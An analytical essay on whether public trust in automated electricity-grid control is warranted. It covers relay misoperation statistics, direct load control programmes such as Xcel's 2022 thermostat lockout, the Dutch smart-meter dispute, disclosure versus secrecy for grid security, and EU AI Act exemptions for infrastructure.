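The Center Square's article gives the answer options but not the exact question, so "trust" might have meant expecting steady power, fair prices or safety from hackers. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 55% would be about two percentage points. The article's party results (66% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats trust the grid) need more caution because the numbers it gives for Republicans, Democrats and independents add up to 3,220 people, not 2,659. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), another article about the same survey, gives numbers that do add up. Gallup's article gives neither the number of people interviewed nor the dates.

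In the OECD survey, 43% of respondents were confident that AI would make government services better suited to individual needs, but only 32% were confident that agencies would protect personal information. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether people would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not. Individuals who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not necessarily more optimistic than others. The best predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, which suggests that institutional cues matter, though a correlation can't prove it.

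People who say they know more about AI can be more optimistic about it even while their country as a whole becomes both more familiar with AI and more wary of it. About three in ten OECD respondents who said they could explain AI to others were very optimistic about government use of it, compared with about one in ten of those who didn't know the term. But the share of Americans who told Gallup they were knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

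Averaging the 55% who trust the grid and the 27% who trust businesses to use AI does not show that about 41% would trust a grid run by AI. Even if both polls had described the same population, the share who trusted both the grid and business AI could be anywhere from zero to 27%. People who trust both might still distrust a grid run by AI, since some may trust the grid only because they believe people control it. Others may distrust AI in a shopping app but accept it from a utility that has served them well.

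Pollsters can test whether trust depends on what makes the decision by dividing respondents at random and telling each group that something different will cut power to some streets in an emergency, such as a relay with a fixed setting, a learned model or a member of staff. Any difference in trust between the groups would then come from the description. The poll should ask separately about trust in the device, the company and the regulator.

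### How often relays act wrongly

North American companies already report errors in the most common automatic decisions on a high-voltage grid. These errors, called misoperations, occur when a protection system fails to act when it should, acts too slowly, or disconnects something unnecessarily. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted 19,370 operations and 1,085 misoperations in 2024. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations. By that definition, the 2024 rate was 5.6%, or about one misoperation for every 18 operations, compared with 6.4% in 2020 and 6.3% in 2023.

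How serious a 5.6% error rate is depends on the type of error. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary disconnections were by far the largest category. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line, so disconnecting a healthy one often has no effect on customers. It becomes dangerous when other lines are already out of service or heavily loaded, and the study quotes a warning that misoperations have worsened most cascading failures. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed involved misoperations. Most of the 1,085 misoperations almost certainly played no part in any of those events.

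The most common causes were incorrect settings and relay failures. A technician can often find either by testing, so many of the errors were probably avoidable.

The rate can also change for reasons that have little to do with the relays. In the north-eastern region it rose from about 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding, but correct operations also became less frequent, probably because of better weather and tree-cutting, and total operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. With 145 misoperations out of 1,559 operations, the rate would still have risen to 9.3%, because the relays had fewer faults to deal with. One company had also changed its reporting criteria. Anyone using these rates therefore needs the counts of both misoperations and total operations.

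Figures for 2025 vary by region. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the rate for most of Texas rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of the year. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects about 6% for the Midwest, similar to the year before. NERC published a new national report in June 2026, which the American Public Power Association (2026) summarises as showing reliable performance in 2025 but a shrinking margin for error.

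NERC's figures cover the high-voltage network, so they are weak evidence about relays on the local circuits that supply streets. They also can't include broken relays that have not yet needed to operate. The annual report reviews trends across the industry rather than individual companies, so customers can't use it to compare their utility with others. NERC (2026) plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, but intends it to help protection engineers understand events rather than to add performance measures.

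### Outages, tests and accountability

Outage records are easier for the public to understand, but they reflect many causes. More than 4.7 million customers lost power after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, a figure that mainly reflects wind, trees and flooding. To judge automatic control equipment, a regulator needs to know whether it made each outage larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been.

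A single year's data can also mislead. NERC reports that during the most serious supply emergencies, North American operators deliberately disconnected customers for 71 hours in 2021, 56.5 hours in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.4 in 2024. Someone who looked at only one year could have concluded that the problem was out of control (2021) or solved (2023). In 2025, Texas had no energy emergencies and came through two winter storms without significant trouble, but its relay error rate rose.

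Tests can find faults that the outage record hasn't revealed. Technicians can feed a load-shedding relay an artificial signal of 59.4 hertz and check that it signals the breaker to open within the approved time, without disconnecting any customers. This is a stronger check than reading the setting, since a relay with the correct setting may still have a broken output. Someone other than the company that installed the relays should choose which ones to test and carry out the tests. If 60 relays chosen at random from a large number all pass, the test narrows the plausible share that would fail to between zero and almost 5%.

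Accountability is harder to measure, but a useful sign is whether the same fault happens twice. Part of the 2024 increase in misoperations in the north-east came from equipment that misoperated again before its owner finished the planned repair. A regulator can ask each company for a list of overdue repairs, the person responsible for each and the penalty for missing the deadline. When NERC scores the impact of misoperations, it also treats those with an unknown cause as more serious, because nobody can be sure of preventing a repeat.

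### What twenty years without a collapse can prove

Error rates are useful for events that happen hundreds of times a year. The total collapse of a grid is so rare that many have no recent example to count, and a utility may offer the absence of one as proof of safety. Suppose a grid has gone 20 years without a collapse. If the chance of a collapse is p each year, and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of 20 clean years in a row is

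(1 − p)^20

Setting the probability of 20 years without a collapse equal to 5% gives the highest annual risk still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that risk, a grid would collapse about once every seven years on average, but one such grid in twenty would still go 20 years without a collapse.

The yearly risk may be far lower than 14%, and engineering studies may give good reasons to think so. The calculation shows only how little the clean record proves on its own.

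| Years without a collapse | Highest yearly risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For longer records, dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. Showing from the record alone that the yearly risk is below 1% would take 299 years, longer than any public electricity grid has existed.

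Combining records from ten similar grids, each with 20 years without a collapse, provides 200 years of experience and can lower the upper limit on the yearly risk of collapse to about 1.5%. But neighbouring grids may share weather, a relay manufacturer and a mistaken assumption, in which case they provide much less evidence than 200 separate years would. Near misses are often more informative than a simple count of collapses, in which a winter of near misses looks the same as a mild one. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026) reports no significant disruptions in that winter's storms, yet NERC's chief executive said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

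### When the system has changed

The calculation also assumes that conditions stayed the same for all 20 years. In Texas, solar generation rose by 775% between 2020 and 2025, and storage capacity grew from 953 MW to 17,484 MW. If changes like these make all but the last three years irrelevant, the record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 63%. That would be too pessimistic for most grids, since the wires, many of the relays and the staff's experience remain. But the utility should have to explain which parts of the old record still apply.

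New kinds of customer can change a grid as much as new power stations can. Texas RE describes how a failed component on a high-voltage line in Virginia led about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand to disappear at once. The grid coped without serious trouble, but it had not historically lost so much demand at once after a fault, so its earlier record included no test of this kind. The American Public Power Association reports that data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW twice in 2025.

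The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and airline pilots generally didn't know it existed until after the first of two crashes. The crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Passengers who trusted the 737 MAX because of the 737's history were relying on evidence from aircraft without this software. Most of them, unlike Boeing and the American regulator, were not in a position to know about the change.

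This problem arises more often with learned models, because a utility may retrain one every month. Throwing out all earlier evidence each time would be excessive, but the utility should at least test the new version in simulation on the same past emergencies as the old one and investigate any case where their decisions differ. A fixed-rule relay needs the same care when someone changes its setting, or when the grid around it changes and the setting doesn't.

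### Matching the response to the system

Trust is warranted only for a particular task. Anyone judging whether to trust a system should first write down what people are relying on it to do. They should then ask for evidence that the current version does it, that someone independent has checked, and that a named person must repair the system and answer for it if it fails.

The invented utility in the sample inventory entry would pass only part of this test. Technicians have confirmed the settings of 26 of its 30 load-shedding relays, but the entry doesn't show that anyone has tested whether the relays would open their circuits. If the four unvisited relays are the hardest to reach, they may also be the worst maintained. The entry names a person responsible for the settings but no independent tester. Trust in the settings is mostly warranted, but there isn't yet enough evidence to trust that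 all 30 relays would work.

A regulator can then compare this with what customers believe.

| | Sound system | Unsound system |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Keep testing and publishing the results; check again after any change | Warn the people who depend on it, limit what it may do, and repair it |
| **Low trust** | Find out what people distrust, and let someone they trust inspect it | Repair it before trying to improve its reputation; use the fallback meanwhile |

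High trust in an unsound system is the most dangerous combination, because nobody presses for repairs. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators didn't realize their alarm system had failed, and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. Disclosing such a problem is the right response, but it lowers trust, at least for a time, so a utility may resist it. A regulator therefore needs its own power to publish the problem, unless doing so would help an attacker.

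People may distrust a sound system for reasons unrelated to how well the relay works. They may think that the utility puts shareholders first, or that their district always loses power before the one next door, and they may be right. An advertising campaign may not address these complaints, and a test certificate would not. The utility might resolve the complaint about districts by publishing the order of disconnection and letting a consumer advocate examine how it chose that order. Doing so might also show that the order needs to change.

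Distrust of an unsound system is warranted, and an apology from the company doesn't oblige customers to trust the system again. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing had to change the software before they let it fly again. A power grid, however, can't shut down while engineers repair one controller, so it needs a tested fallback.

Often nobody knows whether a system is sound. The regulator then has to compare the harm of trusting an unsound system with the harm of distrusting a sound one. Testing four more relays might take a technician a few days. If they are left untested and all four fail in an emergency, the grid will shed 20 MW less load than its planners expected, and relays in other districts may have to disconnect more customers to compensate.

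## Asking households to accept automatic control of their appliances

Many utilities now pay households to let them remotely adjust thermostats, water heaters, car chargers or home batteries when the grid is short of power. The industry calls this direct load control, a form of demand response. Customers never see the relays that can cut power to their street, so direct load control is probably the first automated decision system on the grid that many of them can notice. It is often also the only one they can refuse.

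### What happens during an event

Typically, the utility schedules an event when it forecasts that demand late on a hot afternoon will come close to the power available. Its software then sends an instruction over the internet, usually through the thermostat's manufacturer, to every enrolled home.

Xcel Energy adjusts customers' thermostats through AC Rewards, a programme it runs in Colorado and several other American states. Its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the results of an evaluation of the 2020 season in Colorado by the consultancy Guidehouse. There were 15 control events that summer, each lasting four or six hours between 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. The thermostats cooled homes more than usual for two hours before each event, then raised the target temperature by 4°F (about 2°C) so that the air conditioners ran less while the rooms warmed up. Some other programmes instead switch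 the air conditioner off and on, for example every 15 minutes.

A customer who gets too hot can normally override the event. Google, which makes Nest thermostats, tells Xcel customers they can stop taking part at any time by changing the temperature. Customers receive bill credits, which in Colorado have been $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. The annual credit works out to about $1.67 per event in a summer like 2020.

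Automatic control of heating and cooling is harder for households to accept than control of other appliances, because people can feel the change in temperature. Other appliances are easier to control without anyone noticing. A water heater can switch off for a while because its tank stays hot for hours, and a car charger can pause as long as the car is ready by morning. A home battery can supply the house in place of the grid, though its owner may want to keep some charge in case of a power cut.

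### What people say and what they do

Michael Fell and colleagues published an experiment in 2015 that tested whether British people would accept this kind of control. *Taking Charge* (Fell, 2016) describes it in detail. The researchers randomly divided 2,002 bill-payers into five groups and showed each group a different electricity tariff. Two tariffs had prices that rose and fell, either at fixed times or at times announced the day before. Another two added a thermostat that the customer could set to respond to those prices automatically. The fifth let the supplier switch the customer's heating off and on for short periods.

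Direct control was the most popular tariff. In that group, 37% of people said they would sign up and 30% said they wouldn't, while for the other tariffs 25% to 30% would sign up and 33% to 43% wouldn't. Each group had about 400 people, so the seven-point lead of supporters over opponents could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that direct control was more popular than the other four tariffs, since the difference was statistically significant for three of them and just short of significance for the fourth. People also rated direct control the easiest to use, perhaps because they wouldn't have to do anything.

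But the offer was generous. The supplier could change the room temperature by less than 1°C, customers could override it as often as they liked, and electricity cost 12p a unit instead of 14p. A cut of that size would save a little over £100 a year on the average British gas bill of £752, but Fell cites an estimate that interrupting heat pumps may be worth only £10 to £15 a year. Participants also had to imagine that their heating was electric, although more than 80% of British homes used gas.

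Far fewer people join real programmes. In 2022, 22,000 of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado belonged to AC Rewards, according to Boston 25 News. That is under 2%, though many of the others would have lacked central air conditioning or a suitable thermostat. Guidehouse blamed low enrolment largely on a cumbersome sign-up process. After Xcel introduced a simpler online form and renewed its marketing, the number of enrolled devices tripled between May and August 2020. Public attitudes probably did not change that much in three months, so enrolment figures are a poor measure of how many people object to automatic control.

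Most people who joined stayed. About 4% left each year, which would leave roughly 82% of an original group after five years, and 90% of those surveyed said they were likely to continue. In surveys after events, 20% of respondents said they had overridden the adjustment, compared with 44% of those who knew an event was happening. If everyone who overrode it knew about the event, then fewer than half of respondents knew. The overall rate is therefore low partly because many people didn't notice the event. It is also self-reported, and a regulator could get a better figure by requesting the thermostats' records.

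Guidehouse also surveyed a random sample of customers after a day with no event. Nearly half of the 83 respondents still reported a change in comfort, so some of the discomfort that people blame on remote control may have other causes. The same check would be useful in any trial.

In Fell's later field trial, heat pumps responded automatically to electricity prices. Heating a home in advance while electricity was cheap could make it too hot, a problem the survey had not tested. Fell concluded that a real system needs an override that works and is easy to use.

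### Colorado, August 2022

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, when it was over 90°F (32°C) outside, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat displayed an "energy emergency" message, and he couldn't change the setting from 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Xcel had locked the thermostats of about 22,000 AC Rewards customers for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that some people complained of indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, along with the heat and heavy air conditioning use.

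All customers in the programme were supposed to have joined voluntarily. An Xcel spokesperson said they knew when they enrolled that they could not always override an event, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022). The programme's Minnesota terms, which Xcel gave to a regulator in 2019, show how a customer might have learned this. They let customers opt out of "most" events, but a separate clause permits mandatory events if NERC's alert system reaches Level 2, and refers the reader to a technical standard for the definition. Customers accepted these terms by ticking a box. The Colorado terms may have been worded differently.

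Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. He had seen similar messages before and had always been able to override them. This was the first lockout in the programme's six years. Guidehouse had already found that some new members weren't sure whether they had enrolled, and that most didn't know their homes would be cooled in advance. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel had promised to give customers better information that year about enrolment and events.

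Other people did not think they had joined anything. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never signed up or received a payment, yet he found his thermostat locked. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repair visit and learned that nothing was wrong with her air conditioner. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on. In Texas in 2021, residents complained about unexplained changes to their thermostats and then learned that they were enrolled in an energy-saving programme, according to Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022).

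Xcel had a serious argument for the lock. According to the Minnesota terms, a grid at Level 2 can no longer meet its customers' expected needs, and the operator may have to disconnect people if other measures fail. Letting one house get warm may spare another a power cut. But Xcel needed to tell customers this before they joined, as prominently as it told them about the $100 credit.

Afterwards, an Xcel vice president called the suggestion of better notice a "terrific point" and warned that continued heat could bring more events. An undated enrolment page for AC Rewards, run by the software company EnergyHub, now states that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". That settles the main complaint if Xcel has given up the power to lock thermostats, but if it has kept that power for emergencies, customers who rely on the page could be surprised again.

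### The Netherlands, 2009

In 2008 the Dutch government proposed to put a smart meter in every home without asking households whether they wanted one. It told people that detailed information about their energy use would help them save. According to *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012), under the two bills the meters would also send the network company a reading every 15 minutes for electricity and every hour for gas. The company could cut off a home's supply remotely, for example if the customer didn't pay or there was a disaster. Anyone who refused a meter could face a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

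The Dutch data protection authority objected first. The minister then agreed that suppliers would need a customer's consent to receive the most detailed readings, but daily readings remained compulsory. The lower house passed both bills in July 2008. The consumers' association was still not satisfied and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops, whose history is therefore partly an account of their own success. They argued that the readings could reveal when people were at home and how they lived, and that the government hadn't shown why it needed so much detail or why the meters had to be compulsory.

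The prison sentence alarmed many senators. *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters* (van Staden ten Brink, 2009) reports that some also feared hackers could intercept the readings. According to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (the Senate), the minister herself no longer regarded the expected 2% energy saving as a firm figure. On 7 April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills unless the government changed them.

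The revised law, which the Senate accepted in February 2011, let people keep their old meter or have a smart one that the network company didn't read remotely. Those who accepted remote reading could choose the standard readings, about every two months, or more frequent ones. A consumer group, two academics and a sceptical Senate won these choices for households, who had not needed to refuse meters one by one.

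The Netherlands has since restored some of the compulsion. From 1 January 2026 every small connection must have a smart or digital meter, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025), and an inspectorate enforces this. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the association of network companies, now has to explain to customers why they must replace their old meters. However, other rules in the Staatscourant (2025) still provide for meters that can't communicate or whose communication is switched off, so households can apparently still refuse remote reading.

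### Choices for a programme designer

A designer must first decide whether people join by choice or by default. Joining by choice gives the utility a record of agreement, but few people will join if the form is tedious. Automatic enrolment brings in many more, including some who will later say, like Nunley, that they never agreed. It is easiest to defend for a car charger that always finishes by morning, and hardest for air conditioning in the home of someone who is ill. Even programmes that people choose to join can enrol some devices by default. Under Google's agreement, any further Nest thermostat at the same address joins automatically. Guidehouse recommended sending every new member a confirmation, which is cheap and would help whether people join by choice or by default.

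Households can more easily understand an offer of automatic thermostat control if it limits how much the temperature can change and for how long. According to EnergyHub, Colorado Springs Utilities' Peak Energy Rewards programme changes the temperature by no more than four degrees for no more than four hours, and avoids weekends and holidays except in a rare emergency. However, a shortage may last longer than four hours. A utility can cover six hours by controlling half the homes for three hours and then the other half, but this halves the reduction at any moment. People who are vulnerable to heat also need a maximum room temperature, because a four-degree change takes one home from 74°F to 78°F and another from 82°F to 86°F.

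The ability to override automatic control is customers' most valuable protection, but it also creates the biggest uncertainty for the grid. Suppose 20,000 air conditioners each use 1.5 kW less during an event, for a total of 30 MW. If the utility expects 20% of customers to override, it plans for 24 MW. If 44% do so on the hottest afternoon of the year, it gets only 16.8 MW, which is 30% less than planned. The shortfall could be larger, because an air conditioner in a house that has warmed up may run without stopping and draw more power than it did before the event.

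A rise in overrides matters more in a larger programme. All of Xcel's demand response in Colorado, including that of large businesses, could provide 495 MW, or 7% of peak demand, according to a draft study by Hledik, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022). The 7 MW lost in the example would be about 0.1% of that peak. If thermostats supplied all 495 MW, the same rise in overrides would remove about 150 MW.

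South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy whether every customer could opt out at the same time. In *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), Xcel answered that they could, except in mandatory events required by the regional system operator. Preventing customers from overriding the controls makes the reduction in demand more dependable, but a small programme can get nearly the same result by enrolling more homes and allowing for some overrides. A utility that needs to prevent overrides could offer a separate contract with higher pay and an exemption for medical need.

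Advance notice lets people close the blinds or go out, and saves them from calling a repair company. But it may increase overrides. In Colorado, people who knew about events overrode them more often, though some may have known only because they felt hot. Most of those who recalled no notice said they wanted it. Withholding notice so that customers don't object would make the programme depend on their ignorance. In 2020 the only advance notice came through the thermostat's app, and Guidehouse suggested adding email or text messages.

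A flat yearly payment is simple, but it rewards people who override every event. The same regulator asked why Xcel should pay them. Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option. Paying for each completed event would be fairer to those who take part, but it would give poor households a reason to stay in dangerously hot rooms. A payment for joining, with a small bonus for each event and no penalty for overriding, would reduce that pressure.

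The operator can be the utility, the manufacturer or a company that manages devices for both. A utility answers to a regulator and can see what the grid needs. Manufacturers often have the better app, but people who hadn't joined AC Rewards asked Guidehouse's researchers why a thermostat company was emailing them about an Xcel programme. Involving more companies spreads personal data more widely and leaves a customer with a locked thermostat unsure whom to call. Alternatively, the customer's own device can respond to prices within limits the customer sets. In Fell's experiment, adding this kind of automation made unpredictable prices about as acceptable as prices that changed at fixed times. It leaves the customer in charge, but the utility can be less certain how much demand will fall.

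### Where individual consent stops working

AC Rewards can operate with under 2% of Xcel's customers enrolled because each thermostat affects mainly one home. A load-shedding relay cuts power to a whole neighbourhood, so it can't exclude a house whose owner refused. If 1,000 homes share a circuit and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so a utility that needed everyone's consent could disconnect almost no circuits.

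Utilities could in principle use meters with remote switches to spare individual homes from emergency power cuts. But a household that refused disconnection would still benefit when cutting off its neighbours prevented a wider blackout, so everyone would have a reason to refuse and leave the burden to others. A right to refuse would make no sense for a relay that disconnects a fallen power line, because the live wire could kill someone who never agreed to the risk.

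In *Smart metering under EU data protection law*, Knyrim and Trieb (2011) opposed requiring each consumer's consent for smart meters, partly because the investment would pay off only if the vast majority of homes had one. Cuijpers and Koops doubted that economic benefits alone could justify making them compulsory. Under the European human rights test they applied, interference with private life must have a basis in law, serve a pressing social need, use the least intrusive means that would work, and be proportionate.

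Load shedding would easily meet the test's requirement of need, since the alternative may be a blackout for everyone. Particular plans may have more trouble meeting the other requirements. If a shortage develops over hours, a regulator can ask whether the utility called on paid volunteers before it disconnected anyone. Even if it develops within seconds, the regulator can ask why the relays are on some streets and not others.

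## Deciding what to publish about systems that must also be kept secure

When a customer asks why her circuit has a load-shedding relay and the next one does not, the utility may answer that the information is confidential. It may have a good reason. Someone who knew which substations held the relays could disable the relays before attacking a power station, leaving the grid without one of its last automatic protections. But a utility that always put the relays in the same poor district could give the same answer, and nobody outside the company could tell the two cases apart.

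A utility rarely has to choose between publishing everything about a system, which would help attackers, and keeping everything secret, which would leave nobody able to show that trust in it is warranted. It can decide separately about each fact by asking who needs it in order to check something, what an attacker could do with it, and how long it would take to change if it leaked, which could be minutes for a password or years for the position of a substation.

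### Sorting the facts about one load-shedding scheme

The invented utility in the sample inventory entry has a peak demand of 3,000 MW. The first stage of its load shedding uses 30 relays to disconnect about 150 MW. The table sorts what the utility knows about this scheme.

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, the frequency at which each stage starts, and the share of demand it disconnects | Everyone | Published rules already give figures like these |
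| Rules for choosing circuits, such as sparing hospitals | Everyone | People can't object to a rule they haven't seen |
| Share of each district's demand in the first stage | Everyone, if the district has several circuits | Shows who bears the burden without identifying a substation |
| How many relays technicians tested, and how many failed | Everyone, after repairs if the fault is widespread | Shows whether the protection works, but not where it is weak |
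| List of circuits and substations, with each relay's test results | Regulator and independent auditor | They need it to check the published figures; an attacker could use it to choose targets |
| Relay model and software version | Regulator and independent auditor | An attacker could look up known flaws |
| Passwords, encryption keys and routes for remote access | The utility's own staff who need them | An auditor can check that staff change the passwords without learning them |

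The district figures are probably the most useful to the public. Suppose one poor district uses 600 of the 3,000 MW but accounts for 60 of the 150 MW cut in the first stage of load shedding. That stage would cut 10% of the district's demand and 3.75% of everyone else's (90 of 2,400 MW). A resident could ask the utility to justify the difference without learning where any relay is.

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal sensitive information when combined. If the utility publishes that its 30 relays are at 30 different substations, and a map shows it has only 34 substations, an attacker can guess most of the locations. A district with one circuit has a similar problem, because its figure can only be zero or 100%. The utility should merge such districts with others before publishing, and compare each new release with what is already public.

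Customers would probably most like to know whether their own address is on the list, and this is the hardest fact to decide whether to publish. If the utility answered by address, a program that checked one address a second could check 1.2 million in two weeks and rebuild the list. Britain accepts this risk for a different kind of power cut. Households there can look up their block in the rota of planned cuts that the government could order during a long shortage. They would have notice of those cuts and could plan around them. Load-shedding relays give no notice, and a fallen tree can cut off a street that isn't on the list, so someone who depends on an oxygen machine needs a battery whether or not their address is listed. It therefore seems reasonable to let only the regulator and auditor see the addresses.

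### Whether secrecy makes a grid safer

Computer-security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain safe even if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

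Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security. An attacker may find a flaw even if no one has published it. Publishing flaws also lets other designers avoid them.

A utility can apply this to load shedding by assuming that an attacker already has the list of substations and asking what damage they could do. The relays in the sample entry measure frequency themselves and have no link to the control centre. If they have no other remote connection, the attacker would have to break into the substations one at a time. If the utility later adds remote access so that technicians don't have to travel, the list becomes much more dangerous. Securing or removing that access would then matter more than hiding the list.

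Attackers haven't needed public documents to learn how these systems work. Those who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had spent months inside the distribution companies' computer networks, where they could study the equipment directly.

Engineers may reply that a grid can't be repaired as quickly as software. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker at the wrong moments, exploiting a weakness known as Aurora. Protecting against it can mean fitting or adjusting equipment at many sites, which no supplier can do quickly. This is a good point, but slow repairs also leave more time for the details to leak. In 2014, the US Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released about 840 pages on Aurora to someone who had asked about an unrelated computer attack of the same name.

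Hall and colleagues describe a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes it after a delay. Software researchers often allow about 90 days. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in 600 relays and the utility's technicians can repair five a week. Repairing them all would take 120 weeks. After 90 days the technicians would have repaired about 65, and publication would expose the remaining 535 or so.

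This justifies a longer delay but not an unlimited one, since a utility without a deadline can keep postponing repairs. A regulator could base the publication date on the repair schedule and require temporary protection, such as switching off remote access.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier, cited by Hall and colleagues, argues that publishing software code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix flaws promptly. Thousands of programmers may use a popular piece of free software and have a reason to read its code. Few people would choose to read a local utility's relay settings, so paying an independent specialist to examine them would probably find more faults than publishing them.

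### American rules on confidential information

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American high-voltage grid, protects "critical energy/electric infrastructure information", meaning specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack. The category excludes information that gives only the general location of equipment. FERC doesn't release protected details in response to freedom-of-information requests, but someone with a legitimate need can apply to see them and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The protection lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it.

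This resembles the sorting in the table in principle, because it depends on what a document contains and lets some outsiders see what the public can't, but people disagree about where to draw the line. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported a FERC analysis which found that losing nine substations on a hot day could black out most of the country. The newspaper left out the list of critical substations, but FERC's acting chairman still condemned the article. The public had a good reason to know that the grid depended on so few sites, and an attacker without the list would have learned little about which ones to target.

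FERC and NERC have also become more secretive about penalties. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million fine for 127 violations of its security standards without naming the company. Later that year, staff at the two bodies proposed publishing the names of companies that broke these standards and the size of their fines. In 2020 they decided to keep the filings confidential instead, because even a name might point attackers to a weak target. That danger is real while the weakness remains. Once an independent inspector has confirmed the repair, the name is much less useful to an attacker, but customers still have a reason to know that their utility neglected its security for years.

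Official guidance on AI in industrial control deals mostly with what suppliers and operators tell each other. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for using AI in equipment that controls physical processes. The principles advise operators to find out from suppliers whether a product contains AI, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and plan for the AI to fail. They also warn against using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for safety decisions in industrial plants. A utility that followed this advice would know much more about its own equipment but might tell its customers nothing, because the principles don't require public disclosure.

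### How the EU's AI Act treats infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use, and Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act includes these uses because a failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity, according to *Recital 55* (reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX).

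High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, technical documentation, automatic records and human oversight. But infrastructure is exempt from several of the provisions through which the public would learn about a system.

*Article 49* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires suppliers to enter most kinds of listed high-risk systems in a mostly public EU database. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and the article has no rule on whether the public may see those registers.

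If a supplier decides that a listed system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, it must still register the system in the EU database, and the article makes no exception for infrastructure. The public could therefore look up a minor tool but not a more dangerous one, which would be in a closed national register. This may be rare. In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects few infrastructure systems to be exempt from high-risk status in this way, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a minor task.

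*Article 27*, also on the Commission's website, requires many organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, but infrastructure is exempt from this too. The assessment identifies which groups of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. If an AI system chose which streets lose power, for example, assessors would consider whether a poor district loses power more often than its neighbours. Public authorities have to put a summary of their findings in the EU database, according to the form reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

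Finally, *Article 86* of the same official text gives people a right to a clear explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. This right excludes infrastructure too, so customers couldn't use it to demand the main reasons an AI controller had cut them off.

Security justifies keeping some infrastructure details out of a public database, but it doesn't justify the other two exemptions in full. A utility could tell a customer that the grid was short of 200 MW and that her circuit was next in the rotation without helping an attacker. The number of requests is a better argument against individual explanations. More than a million customers lost power in Britain in August 2019, and answering each one would have been a huge task, though a single published explanation could have served them all.

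National authorities that protect fundamental rights may still be able to see documents that the public can't. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documents about AI systems through the regulator when they need them for their work, and the article makes no exception for infrastructure. An equality body could use this power to investigate complaints about a district, though it would have no Article 27 assessment to start from.

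### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the three infrastructure exemptions in place. It postponed the high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

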